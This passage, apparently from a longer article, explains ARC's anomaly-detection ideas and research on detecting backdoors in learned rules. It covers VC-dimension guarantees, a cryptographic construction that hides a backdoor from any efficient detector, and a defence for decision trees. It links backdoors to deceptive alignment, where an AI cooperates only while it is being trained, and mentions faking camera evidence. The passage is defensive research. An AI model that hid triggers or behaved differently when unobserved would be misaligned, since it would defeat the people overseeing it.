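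ARC has a separate idea for detecting tampered cameras, which is to delete half the steps of the AI system's plan and check whether the cameras still agree. If the plan was honest, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will still agree. If the plan was to fake the pictures, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi likes the idea but raises a case that ARC has no answer to. If the robber is attacking the cameras and the AI system is defending them, deleting half of its defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the honest system appears to have tampered with them.

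One restricted version of the problem is clearly defined. Suppose people trust a slow system and want to use a faster one trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the two would disagree, and the task is to notice such cases without running the slow system. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. For chess, the slow system might be an exhaustive search of every possible game, and he cannot imagine matching parts of a neural network to parts of that search. A working detector for a pair like this would partly answer him. For the general problem, he thinks that until someone has an algorithm, it may not be meaningful to argue about how many false alarms a detector would raise.

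### A detection guarantee that depends on VC dimension

In a related problem, researchers have proved a guarantee about individual inputs. A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender who has already committed to a detection method:

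1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original rule f from a class of yes-or-no rules.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second rule f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

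The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. As in the PAC definition, the method is fixed first and must work for every distribution and every rule in the class.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could answer yes only on the trigger, and f* only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a rule that answers yes on exactly one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the rule was f or f*.

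With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of VC dimension × ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender relearns the rule by labeling random examples with the rule it was given, then using a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction usually matches f's label. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the given rule's label. The method works because a rule that differs from a normal one only on very few inputs has to be strange, and relearning tends to produce a normal rule.

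For half-spaces over 20 yes-or-no variables, whose VC dimension is at most 21, the constants in the proof give 99% confidence if ε is at most about 1 in 31,500. The limit on ε cannot be much looser in general. If a class shatters d equally likely points, the attacker can start from any labelling and reverse only the trigger's label. This changes the labels of a fraction 1/d of the inputs and gives another labelling in the class, which looks no more unusual than the original.

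This is a partial counterexample to the idea that a relativized criterion can cover only averages. The defender gives a verdict on one input, and the quantity that determines whether a class is learnable also determines how reliable the verdict can be. The counterexample is partial because the confidence is still an average over random triggers and the method never examines how the rule reached its answer.

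Christiano and colleagues want to use backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects that it is in training. They point out that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in the game is chosen at random and a deceptive system's trigger is not. Relearning is also a doubtful remedy when learning produced the deception.

### Structure hidden from efficient analysis

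The method above takes exponential time. If a fast PAC learner exists for the class, it can replace the slow one, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. But Christiano and colleagues prove that for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble circuits so well that two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour are indistinguishable.

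The attacker's f is a scrambled circuit that computes random-looking bits from a secret key. For f*, the attacker damages the key so that it no longer reveals the bit for the trigger, writes the opposite of the correct bit into the circuit, and scrambles the result. An efficient observer sees a random-looking bit either way. A one-sentence explanation could describe the backdoor, but nobody who has only the circuit can find it in a reasonable time.

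A success criterion that required only that a good explanation *exists* would be satisfied here, but it would not help. ARC's reply, as with the train-and-explain version of its principle, is to watch training instead of analysing the finished network. The proof is somewhat encouraging, since a defender with the undamaged key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a network could be obscure in less formal ways.

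Matolcsi mentions a practical objection unrelated to cryptography. By the time ARC has its method, companies may be adapting networks they trained years earlier, and nobody will have observed that training. As he understood it, ARC accepted that this could make the plan unworkable unless a company agreed to train a new network from scratch.

For at least one class, decision trees, looking at the mechanism is enough. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches its leaf after *a* tests in the original and *b* in the backdoored tree, every input with the same results on those tests reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of them. These inputs make up at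 least one in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 40, and one of the two paths must have at least 20 tests. In the original tree, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of such a long path, because each of the at most 1,000 leaves that is that deep is reached by at most one input in 2²⁰. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can count the tests and raise an alarm at 20, without running the tree on any other input.

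Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the tree reached its answer. The obvious extension to logical formulas, checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, fails on a counterexample by Thomas Read. His formula has a backdoor at a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Simplifying the formula to an equivalent one exposes the backdoor, so a defence would have to include that simplification.

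No one knows whether any efficient method can defend formulas in general. Kearns and Valiant showed that formulas are not efficiently learnable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so an efficient defence for them would be evidence that structure can be detected even where it cannot be learned. For ARC's larger plan, the decisive result would be about training. A proof that a training process can hide a backdoor even from an observer who knows the random seed and follows every step would show that watching training is not enough. An explaining algorithm that kept up with a training process designed to hide something would be strong evidence that watching is enough.
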